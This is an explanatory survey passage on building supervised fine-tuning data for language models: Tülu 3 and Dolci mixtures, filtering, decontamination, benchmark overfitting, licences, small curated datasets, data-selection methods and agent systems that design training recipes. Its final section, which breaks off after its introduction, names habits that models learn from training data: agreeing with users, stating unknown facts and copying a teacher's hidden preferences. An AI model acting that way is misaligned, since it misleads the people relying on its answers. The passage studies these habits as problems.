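An assistant has to chat, write code, solve equations and decline some requests, but few datasets teach more than one or two of these skills, so developers combine datasets. The first generalist mixtures, in 2023, did little more than combine existing data. OIG put records from 30 datasets into one conversational format, and Ma and colleagues describe how the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist (COIG) applied OIG's approach to Chinese. BELLE 10M, also Chinese, merged several datasets that the BELLE project had generated with models, so it relied on only one kind of source.

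Developers who merge datasets still have to decide how much of each to include. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the first Tülu models, compared public instruction datasets and found that no single dataset was best for every skill. Lambert and colleagues cite it as evidence that adding data aimed at reasoning, coding and precise instruction-following improves those skills. Their mixture for Tülu 3, and the Dolci mixtures that Ettinger and colleagues built a year later for Olmo 3, required far more selection and testing than the early collections.

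### What the mixtures contain

Lambert and colleagues started with 23,327,961 candidate prompts and used 939,344 for SFT. The cut mainly kept one maths dataset, OpenMathInstruct 2, from dominating the mixture. That dataset supplied 94% of the candidates, and they kept 50,000 of its prompts. They used about two thirds of the other 1.36 million candidates.

Dolci has one SFT mixture for reasoning models (Dolci Think) and another for models that answer directly (Dolci Instruct). The table shows the share of records for each skill, calculated from the published counts.

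| Skill | Tülu 3 | Dolci Think, 7B version | Dolci Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 12.4% | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| Precise instructions, such as word limits | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Maths | 35.6% | 37.8% | 12.5% |
| Coding | 15.1% | 29.5% | 15.3% |
| Science | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | – | – | 21.9% |
| Tool use | – | – | 10.6% |
| Safety | 11.8% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
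| Languages other than English | 10.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Academic tasks and other | 10.1% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Total records | 939,344 | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |

Shares of records can be misleading because records vary greatly in length. Dolci Think has only slightly more records than Dolci Instruct but about 13 times as many tokens, because its responses include reasoning traces. A third of Dolci Think's records are maths examples from OpenThoughts3, which repeat questions with up to 16 responses each.

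How much a long response influences training depends on how the software combines the loss from different tokens. Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and another of 900. If the software averages the loss within each response and then across the two, each token in the short response has nine times the weight of a token in the long one. Summing the loss over all tokens instead weights every token equally, so the long response has nine times the influence of the short one. Lambert and colleagues found that widely used training software could switch between the two methods depending on how it split up a batch. They chose the sum, which generally gave better results on their early mixtures. Under the sum, one 10,000-token reasoning trace contributes as many terms to the loss as 50 chat responses of 200 tokens each.

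### Finding sources and updating responses

To find weak skills, Lambert and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on their previous mixture, Tülu 2, and compared the result with leading models. For each skill that lagged, they collected or generated data and trained a specialist model to estimate how well a general model might do at that skill, ignoring the specialist's other scores. They then combined the best specialist mixtures and kept adding, removing and shrinking datasets.

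The eight-billion-parameter model trained on the final mixture averaged 60.1 on 12 tests, compared with 48.3 for the one trained on the Tülu 2 mixture. It scored higher on MATH (31.5 versus 14.0) and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions (72.8 versus 42.3), but lower on TruthfulQA (46.8 versus 49.4).

Ettinger and colleagues reused much of Tülu 3's material for Dolci but replaced many of the responses. For Dolci Think, they used DeepSeek-R1 to generate new responses to the chat, safety and multilingual prompts, and QwQ-32B for the prompts with precise instructions. They also used QwQ-32B to regenerate the OpenThoughts3 traces that had been cut off at the original limit of 16,000 tokens, raising the limit to 32,000.

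Dolci Instruct includes the OpenThoughts3 science examples with the reasoning traces removed and the answers kept. It also uses responses from GPT-4.1 in place of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its WildChat records pair requests that people typed to an older chatbot with answers from a newer model.

### Filters

If R1 names DeepSeek as its developer in a response, SFT on that response trains the student to say the same about itself. Both teams removed records that mention other models or their developers, and Ettinger and colleagues also removed mentions of a model's knowledge cutoff date. The teams then added records that state the student's correct identity. Tülu 3 has 24 such prompts with hand-written responses, each repeated ten times, and Dolci Think has 290 identity prompts.

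Real users also ask for things a text model can't do. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the WildChat prompts by topic and removed or thinned out plain greetings and requests for images. They say this improved the model's behaviour on an informal, hand-made benchmark.

Other filters removed responses that were empty, unfinished or stuck in a loop, for example repeating the same sentence ten or more times. About 0.1% of QwQ-32B's responses had this kind of mass repetition, including some that reached the correct answer.

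Most filters removed less than 1% of a dataset, but a few removed much more. A newer batch of WildChat shrank from 74,997 records to 36,417, mainly at a stage that removes records tagged as unsafe, among other steps. A set of precise instructions fell from 286,003 records to 135,851, presumably because many responses broke the given constraints.

To keep the reasoning models in English, the team also dropped any response in which Chinese characters made up 5% or more of the text. This removed 3.9% of the OASST1 records. The team applied the same filter to Aya, which was included to teach other languages, so the filter works against one purpose of the mixture. It probably removes many Japanese responses too, since Japanese uses many of the same characters. The published figures for Aya are inconsistent, because the filter reportedly removed 5.6% of its records but the total fell by only 0.3%.

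### Measuring each source

Ettinger and colleagues tested what each source contributes by starting with a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3. They added up to 100,000 examples from one other source at a time and trained an OLMo 2 model on each combination. For coding, they instead replaced the base mix's examples with those from another source. The average in the table covers nine tests.

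| Training data | Average | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| With Aya | 41.9 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| With user chats (WildChat and OASST1) | 44.2 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| With precise instructions | 45.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| With safety data | 40.9 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| With SYNTHETIC-2 (verified reasoning traces) | 47.3 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 |
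| Code swapped for Nvidia's | 34.5 | 22.6 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| Code swapped for Dolci's Python set | 36.9 | 30.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

User chats helped most on the chat test, and precise instructions helped most on IFEval. All five added sources also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, even Aya and the safety data. Perhaps the model had learned so little about conversation from the base mix, which is all maths, code and science, that almost any ordinary request helped. Some of the gain may also come from training on up to twice as many examples. A run with another 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 would have tested this, but the published table doesn't include one.

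A higher average can hide a serious loss on one benchmark. Adding precise instructions raised the average by 6.7 points, more than half of which came from IFEval, but lowered the HumanEval score by 10.4. The drop is unlikely to be chance, because HumanEval also fell in the experiments for Dolci Instruct, where the base mix was already broad. In those experiments, precise instructions raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered HumanEval from 23.2 to 14.6. The cause of the drop isn't clear.

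Those experiments also show how noisy such tests can be. Adding maths data raised the GSM8K score from 30.1 to 39.7, but adding data on following precise instructions, such as word limits, raised it to 42.2. This difference is not enough to conclude that precise-instruction data teaches maths better than maths data does.

Ettinger and colleagues included some of every source because they generally found that each one helped on at least one test. This is a weak criterion when there are nine tests. Nvidia's code data lowered eight of the scores and raised only GPQA, from 31.0 to 33.0. That gain could easily be noise, since GPQA scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points when the team tested finished models three times each. The final mixture still has 113,777 of Nvidia's examples and 466,677 from the Python set that had also lowered the average. The effect of a swap in a small mix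 may not predict the effect of the same data in a mixture 20 times the size, but the published results give little reason to include so much of it.

Lambert and colleagues instead removed one source at a time from the finished Tülu 3 mixture, which measures what each source adds when all the others are present. The differences were smaller. Removing WildChat lowered the average from 60.1 to 58.9 and AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4 to 7.5, while removing the maths data lowered the average to 58.2 and GSM8K from 76.2 to 64.1. Training on the full mixture with different random seeds gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so these losses are larger than the variation between seeds. For the 70-billion-parameter model, though, three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a single run could not have detected a difference of this size.

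The order of training also matters. Ettinger and colleagues got better results when they trained the direct-answer model on Dolci Think before Dolci Instruct. In an intermediate version, this raised the average score on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8, with gains of 5.6 points on MATH and 4.9 on HumanEval.

### Decontamination

Public datasets often contain questions from the tests that developers use to evaluate models. Lambert and colleagues found that 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a set of maths solutions, overlapped with the MATH test, and that 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations overlapped with their safety tests. A model trained on the overlapping examples could score well by remembering them.

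Their rule looks for runs of eight tokens, called 8-grams, that a test question shares with a training prompt. A token in the test question counts as matched if it lies in a shared 8-gram. The two count as overlapping if more than half of the test question's tokens match the same training prompt. The rule ignores responses, since developers often replace them.

Take this invented test question, and for simplicity count each word or number as one token:

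> A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 9 loaves each afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in a week?

The test question about the baker has 21 tokens. Suppose a training prompt is identical except that the baker sells 15 loaves each morning and 7 each afternoon. No 8-gram that contains either number can match, but the 12 tokens after the second number, from "loaves each afternoon" to the end, do match. They make up 57% of the question, so the rule catches the copy. Lambert and colleagues chose this method partly because it finds maths problems in which only the numbers differ.

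Ettinger and colleagues used the same software and settings but describe the rule as a match for at least half of the test question's 8-grams. Only five of the question's 14 match (36%), so the copy would pass if the rule is applied literally. The software presumably still counts tokens, but anyone who rebuilds the check from the written description could get a different dataset.

Neither version would detect a paraphrase. For example, "A bakery gets through a dozen loaves before noon and nine after; what is the weekly total?" shares no 8-gram with the test question. Lambert and colleagues also tried comparing embeddings, which can find paraphrases in principle, but they had trouble distinguishing a reworded test question from a new question on the same subject.

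Training data that matches test questions isn't always removed. Lambert and colleagues treated a dataset as contaminated only if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in at least one test. If they had held that test back for the final evaluation, they dropped the whole dataset. If they had used the test during development, they dropped the dataset if the model didn't need it, and otherwise removed only the matching records. Matching records could remain in datasets below the threshold, so several of these datasets together could overlap with more than 2% of a test's questions.

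Ettinger and colleagues removed the matching parts from all their data, except for false matches such as stock phrases and strings of single mathematical symbols.

Repeated decontamination slightly lowered Tülu 3's scores during development. The model may have lost some useful training, but test questions in the data had probably raised some of the earlier scores.

### What tuning to benchmarks leaves out

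Decontamination removes test questions, but a developer can still build data that resembles a test too closely. Lambert and colleagues checked for this with a second group of tests, whose scores they didn't look at while developing the model. One of these tests used 52 new constraints in place of IFEval's 25. The table shows SFT results for the eight-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | IFEval | New constraints | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics (held back) |
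|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without WildChat | 70.1 | 20.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| Without maths data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The persona data includes 29,980 prompts that GPT-4o wrote using IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points but didn't lower the score on the new constraints, so the model seems to have learned those 25 types and little about following constraints in general. The maths data had a more general benefit, since removing it lowered the score by eight points on MATH and by nine on a maths test that the developers hadn't used.

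The fully trained model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new constraints. Some of the new constraints are much harder, such as one that requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, so this gap is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a similar gap, scoring 80.6 and 26.1. The experiment without the persona data is better evidence because it measures how the same records affect both tests.

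Tuning a model to a benchmark can also teach it the benchmark's format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The Tülu 3 models tended to use LaTeX on the DeepMind questions too, where it often interfered with their reasoning and with the software that extracted their answers.

Some parts of a mixture have no test of their own. About a tenth of Tülu 3's records come from Aya, a multilingual dataset, but neither its development tests nor its held-out tests measure how well the model answers in languages other than English. The same is true of the tests listed for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues had reason to keep Aya because it improved scores on English tests, so their published comparison would not show whether a different multilingual dataset served speakers of other languages better.

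Even with good tests, the best choice depends on which ones go into the average. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models on Dolci Instruct's demonstrations and then its preference pairs, varying the settings of the DPO stage. They ranked the settings by each of 11 tests and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The rankings agreed fairly well among chat tests (0.47 to 0.84, depending on the model's size) but hardly agreed among tests with mostly fixed answers (−0.10 to 0.27). For the four-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for fixed-answer tests was five times the best one for chat tests.

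Mahadik and colleagues varied settings rather than data, but choosing a mixture by its average score has the same problem. A developer who adds two coding tests to the average will probably choose a mixture with more code.

### Licences and origins

A mixture has the same legal problems as its parts, and these can be hard to trace. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them and often listed the wrong one for the rest. Because many datasets are also compilations of other datasets, Lambert and colleagues traced the contents of each compilation by hand and removed the parts that had problems.

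They excluded ShareGPT because its users had shared their conversations without agreeing to have them released as a dataset or used in training. They instead used WildChat, whose users had agreed to both. ShareGPT had also spread into other datasets, so they removed its prompts from UltraFeedback and left out HelpSteer2 entirely, since Nvidia had collected HelpSteer2's human ratings for responses to prompts that came partly from ShareGPT.

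For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed ShareGPT prompts from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset and rejected data whose licence was unclear or barred commercial use. From one Nvidia collection, they took only reasoning samples by DeepSeek and Qwen models that no Llama model had helped produce, probably because of Meta's licence. The Llama 3.1 licence lets developers train other models on Llama's output but requires those models' names to begin with "Llama".

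Other companies set different conditions. When Lambert and colleagues generated responses with GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. It is less clear whether a company's terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset and never agreed to them.

When Ettinger and colleagues announced Olmo 3, they said anyone could download all its training datasets "without any license restrictions". The Allen Institute can waive its own rights, but not those of the people and companies whose text the datasets contain. For example, Dolci Instruct includes new responses from GPT-4.1, so a company planning to build a commercial chatbot on it would still need to check OpenAI's terms.

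### Releases since Dolci

In June 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, and said that Nemotron-Post-Training-v3, a large public collection, contained "major portions" of the model's fine-tuning data (NVIDIA, 2026). The SFT data is synthetic and covers code, maths, science, tool use, instruction-following, structured output, general knowledge, and tasks that require finding and combining information from long documents. NVIDIA also released its reinforcement learning datasets and the software environments used for that training.

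NVIDIA released only portions of the SFT data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so outsiders can't repeat the Tülu 3 and Dolci experiments on the exact mixture that trained the model. The SFT mixture also accounts for less of what a model like this learns, because after SFT and reinforcement learning, Nemotron 3 Ultra went through a further stage in which strong teacher models guided it on its own attempts at tasks. The model generates the text for that stage during training, so a fixed set of prompts and responses can't fully capture it.

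A model can also change a great deal without new data. For Olmo 3.1 Think, released in December 2025, Ettinger and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on the existing Dolci prompts for 21 more days on 224 processors. The model's score on IFBench, another test of how well models follow precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

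## How much data is enough, and does selecting it help?

Dolci Think has about 2.27 million demonstrations, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that 1,000 good ones can be enough. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. If that is right, a small set of carefully prepared examples should provide most of the benefit of a very large one.

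### A thousand careful examples

The researchers who built LIMA wanted varied prompts and uniform responses. Three quarters of the examples came from websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. For Stack Exchange, the researchers took high-scoring questions whose best answer had a score of at least 10. A program then dropped answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The researchers wrote another 200 prompts and responses themselves, in a consistent tone, and the remaining 50 examples came from Super-NaturalInstructions.

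LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model fine-tuned on this data. Crowdworkers compared its responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 records.

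In smaller experiments, ChatGPT graded the responses of a seven-billion-parameter model from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, while using up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no clear difference. Adding a missing format took few examples. LIMA's 1,000 examples included no conversations, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in test chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

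All these tests measured how much a judge liked responses to open-ended requests, not accuracy on problems with known answers, so they could easily have missed a large difference in skill.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how large that difference can be. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24%. It seems to have favored chatbot-style explanations even when they were wrong. Preference tests don't always fail like this, since GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on questions that require combining several facts.

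### Style and skill improve at different rates

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of data, from 100 examples of one skill up to 10,000. Most formatting mistakes disappeared after the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more. Accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. Suppose $b$ is 5 (an invented value) and a model scores 40% after 1,000 examples. It would score about 46% after 2,000 and 63% after 10,000. The gain per example shrinks quickly, so over a short range the scores can look like they have levelled off. The law must eventually fail, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

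Style and skill aren't completely separate. In maths, the total number of mistakes tracked formatting mistakes almost as closely as it tracked reasoning mistakes. Even so, the experiment explains how LIMA's result is compatible with the evidence for large datasets. A thousand examples can teach a good base model how an assistant responds, and many more can still improve its maths or coding.

Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites research on memory-saving fine-tuning in which a model trained on 9,000 conversations did better on chatbot tests than one trained on 450,000 examples from a public instruction collection. However, models with higher chatbot scores did not consistently have higher knowledge scores.

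### Small datasets for reasoning

Maths reasoning looks like a skill that should need a lot of data, but two projects in early 2025 taught it with about 1,000 examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They then reduced the set in three steps:

1. **Quality.** They removed failed requests and badly formatted records, which left 51,581.
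2. **Difficulty.** They removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** They repeatedly picked a subject at random, then a question within it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000.

They also let 384 questions skip the last two steps because they trusted the sources. Only 53.6% of the final solutions were correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

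In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of maths problems. They removed those a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, then those strong reasoning models usually solved, and ended with 817. They chose solutions that explained difficult steps at length and often checked intermediate results.

Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

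| Tested by | Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| | 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| | 1,000 selected (s1) | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| | All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | None | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| | 817 selected (LIMO) | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2 | 80.6 |

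These results are less precise than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and s1's selection and its full pool differ by just one. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that the true difference lies between 13 points in favour of the selection and 20 points in favour of the full pool. The two teams also reported scores ten points apart for the same model before fine-tuning, one using a single answer per problem and the other averaging the scores of 16 answers.

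Ye and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity, but their comparison may be unfair to OpenThoughts. Guha and colleagues reported 89.0% on 500 MATH problems for a model trained on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples, well above the 80.6% that Ye and colleagues report. The NuminaMath solutions are short explanations rather than long reasoning traces, so the comparison with NuminaMath changes the type of response as well as the amount of data.

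The starting model mattered a lot. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples, it solved 10.0% of the AIME problems and about 60% of the MATH problems. Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on better maths and code, which supports the idea that a small dataset draws out abilities a model already has. Qwen's developers had also already fine-tuned both models, whereas LIMA started from a base model, so the 817 examples were a small addition to the many used earlier.

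More data still produced stronger models. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. It had a different teacher, so dataset size may not explain the whole gap, but the OpenThoughts models also kept improving as their datasets grew to 1.2 million examples. A thousand examples can get a capable model to write long, useful traces, but they don't seem to be enough for the best results.

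### Four selection methods

*LIMA* chose its examples largely by hand, and other researchers soon tried to automate the choice. The simplest method is to have a model grade every record. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 responses from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. When people compared answers to 160 prompts, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on this selection won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33 against one trained on all of Alpaca.

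Their other results show the limits of this method. The smaller model's MMLU score was 38.8 after training on the selection and 40.9 after training on everything. The filter also removed 88% of the coding records, compared with 82% of all records, because a judge that sees one record at a time can't keep a dataset balanced. The model showed no advantage in coding. More data still helped among the records that passed the filter, since training on all 9,229 worked better than training on a random 3,000 or 6,000 of them.

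Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, instead measured how much a prompt helps a model predict the response. Their instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score is

$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

where $L(y \mid x)$ is the average loss per response token when the model sees the prompt, and $L(y)$ is the average loss when it sees only the response. Here are three invented records:

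| Prompt | Response | Loss without prompt | Loss with prompt | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | The capital of France is Paris. | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Write a fable about a proud heron. | A suitable fable | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| How do I make lentil soup? | Advice on tax returns | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 |

In the first record, the prompt gives away almost the whole response, so the model has little left to learn. In the third, the prompt makes the response harder to predict, which suggests that the prompt and response don't belong together. The method discards records that score above 1 and keeps the highest-scoring records below that, so it would choose the fable.

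The model's scores mean little until it has some ability to follow instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the prompts into 100 clusters by embedding, took ten records from each, and trained the model once on these 1,000 before scoring the rest.

Training on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest instruction-following difficulty (IFD) scores, instead of the full dataset, raised the AlpacaEval score from 26.5 to 34.7 but lowered MMLU from 41.7 to 36.5. IFD is higher when the prompt helps less in predicting the response, so it probably favours long, open-ended responses. A few sentences into a fable, for example, the text itself reveals the subject, and the prompt adds little to the remaining predictions. Researchers still use the method. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes keeping the top tenth of a translation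 pool by IFD, about 1.75 million examples.

Selecting records only by their individual scores can produce many near-copies of one good example. To avoid this, a developer can rank the records by score, go down the list, and skip each record whose embedding is too close to one already selected. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) introduced DEITA, which selects records for complexity, quality and diversity. Its models matched or beat leading open models trained on ten times as many examples.

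The methods so far look for data that is good in general. LESS looks for data that will help with a particular task, and needs a few examples of that task. Like the influence scores for preference pairs, it compares gradients. *LESS* (2024) and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describe the steps:

1. Train a small set of added weights on a random part of the pool, and save several checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in training).
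2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient for every task example and the weight update that every candidate would cause. The two differ because the usual optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients using a record of earlier ones.
3. Compress these very long lists of numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between them.
4. Score each candidate by its similarity to the task examples, and keep the best.

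For a task example $q$ and a candidate $z$, the score is

$$\text{influence}(q, z) = \sum_t w_t \cos\big(g_t(q), u_t(z)\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at checkpoint $t$, $u_t$ is the update, and $w_t$ is the checkpoint's weight. If the two point the same way, the cosine is 1. If they are at right angles, it is 0, and training on the candidate should do little for the task. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one processor in the original experiments, while the final selection took less than a minute.

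### Selecting from millions of records

Most of these methods were shown to work by choosing about 10,000 records from pools of 50,000 to 200,000. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested them on all 5.8 million records in the sources from which Tülu 2's developers drew their training set. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and averaged its scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, reading and chat.

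Their own method, RDS+, represents each record by the model's internal activations, averaged over the text with more weight on later tokens. It then cycles through the target tasks' examples, each time adding the record most similar to the current example. For the first two columns of scores, the researchers selected a separate dataset for each test, while for the last column they selected one dataset for all seven.

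| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, equal shares from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive | too expensive |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
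| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Tülu 2's own mixture | – | – | 49.5 |

With 326,000 records, only RDS+ and one of the embedding methods beat balanced random selection. Several methods did worse with the larger pool, even though it contained everything in the smaller one. A larger pool has more records with extreme scores, and some of these are probably strange rather than useful. IFD's results varied widely between tests. In the 326,000-record comparison, it had the best AlpacaEval score (57.4) among methods that used either the seven tests' own examples or no examples. But it scored only 17.0 on SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, where balanced random selection scored 87.9. These scores are consistent with a preference for long, open-ended responses.

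Random selection requires no computation by the model, while RDS+ runs the model over the whole pool of 5.8 million records. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training takes three times as much computation per token as scoring, and they trained for two passes over the selected data. If records are equally long, scoring the pool therefore takes as much computation as training on about 970,000 records. A developer who selected 10,000 records would use nearly 100 times as much computation for scoring as for training.

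At equal total compute, RDS+ beat random selection only when it selected about 326,000 records or more. At those sizes, it led by an average of two points. With 326,000 records, about 6% of the pool, it did about as well as training on the whole pool, and with over a million it did better. Developers can reduce the compute needed for scoring by using a smaller model, which worked nearly as well, or by reusing scores for several selections.

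Much of RDS+'s advantage depends on having examples similar to the questions in each test. When Ivison and colleagues gave it WildChat conversations instead, its average fell from 50.9 to 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection. With prompts from Arena-Hard, it averaged 50.4, and the researchers concluded that a good set of examples can generalise to unseen tasks. Their experiment with Tülu 3's pool doesn't support this. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.1 when RDS+ used examples similar to the test questions, 74.7 with balanced random selection, and only 67.3 when RDS+ used Arena-Hard prompts.

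In the same experiment, Tülu 3's official mixture scored 73.3, slightly less than a random selection of the same size. Random selection is therefore a hard baseline to beat. The result doesn't show that the developers' effort was wasted, because the official mixture is also meant to teach safety and other skills that the seven tests don't cover.

### Agents that choose and write the data

Selection methods only score each record, whereas a person building a dataset would train a model, look at its mistakes and change the data. *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system of AI agents built to do this. The paper lists six kinds of change: adjusting proportions, removing records, repairing them, replacing responses, writing new examples and changing the order.

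At first, one agent running GPT-5.5 did the whole job. It had to use a pool of instruction-following data to raise Qwen3-1.7B-Base's scores on IFEval and IFBench. In 11.5 hours it submitted 33 recipes, all of which changed only the proportions of different categories. The ninth was the best. Logs and other output filled the agent's context, the text it can take into account at once, so the software had to replace that text with a summary ten times.

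AutoSFT divides the work. In each round:

1. A lead agent chooses a data recipe.
2. An executor agent trains and tests the model, then returns a short report and the locations of the results, which keeps the logs out of the lead agent's context.
3. Four analysis agents study the training data, the model's failures, the training loss and earlier rounds. Each proposes one change.
4. A synthesis agent writes examples for skills that the pool barely covers. A program checks that they meet the stated requirement, and another check looks for overlap with the test questions.
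5. The lead agent decides what to change and starts the next round.

The system needs controls for noise because it tries so many recipes. When the agent in the single-agent run accidentally repeated its best recipe, the scores fell by 1.5 points on IFEval and 2.5 on IFBench. He et al. therefore retrain from the base model in every round, limit each recipe to a fixed number of tokens, and average ten evaluations of each instruction-following model. Before training, the lead agent must also record what it expects to happen and why. Afterwards it checks separately whether the score rose and whether the predicted change in behaviour appeared.

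With recipes of up to 3 million tokens, adding the analysis agents raised the best IFEval score in 30 rounds from 60.6 to 67.1. Without them, the best score was only 62.4 even after 50 rounds. In another comparison, with up to 100 million tokens, adding the synthesis agent raised the best IFEval score from 78.2 to 81.6 and the best IFBench score from 49.0 to 52.0. The IFEval gain did not depend on a single recipe, since every score from round 9 onwards was higher than the best score without the synthesis agent.

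New examples helped with only some skills. The model repeated a prompt correctly about 40% of the time before training on the synthesis agent's examples of this task, and 75.6% afterwards. It still scored zero on a constraint about odd and even numbers of syllables after three batches of examples.

The gains also transferred to coding. On MBPP+, a version of the MBPP tests, the single agent made no lasting progress. The system with analysis agents reached 64.8%, and the full system reached 65.8% in fewer rounds. A 20-round run with synthesis requires about $1,900 in model fees and 130 processor-hours.

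He and colleagues ran each search only once, on one small model, so another search could give a different gap. The instruction-following searches also used the test scores to decide what to change. The Tülu 3 experiments showed that a model can learn IFEval's constraints without getting better at new ones.

The amount of data may have mattered more than the extra agents. The best IFEval scores in the three comparison runs were 62.4 with 3 million tokens, 67.8 with 10 million and 78.2 with 100 million, a gain of roughly ten points for each tenfold increase in data. The runs differed in other ways, but the pattern resembles the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

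Other systems automate parts of the same process. He and colleagues describe TREX, which searches a tree of possible training recipes; AutoSelection, which searches for sequences of selection operations on a fixed pool; and DataChef, which trains a model to propose recipes. Autodata and ANDES concentrate on generating data. Autodata revises its generation strategy according to how well a model solves the problems it generates. He and colleagues argue that AutoSFT has an advantage because it can both select and generate data, but they compared only the designs and did not run the rival systems on the same pool and budget.

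PostTrainBench lets the agents it tests choose the training method as well as the data. In 84 runs, almost all the agents settled on SFT and spent most of their remaining effort revising the data.

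## Which unintended habits do models take from their data?

Most ways of choosing data depend on test scores, so they can miss a habit that no test measures. Researchers have tried to trace several such habits to fine-tuning data. These habits include agreeing with the user, padding responses with stock phrases, stating facts the model doesn't know, and copying a teacher model's hidden preferences.

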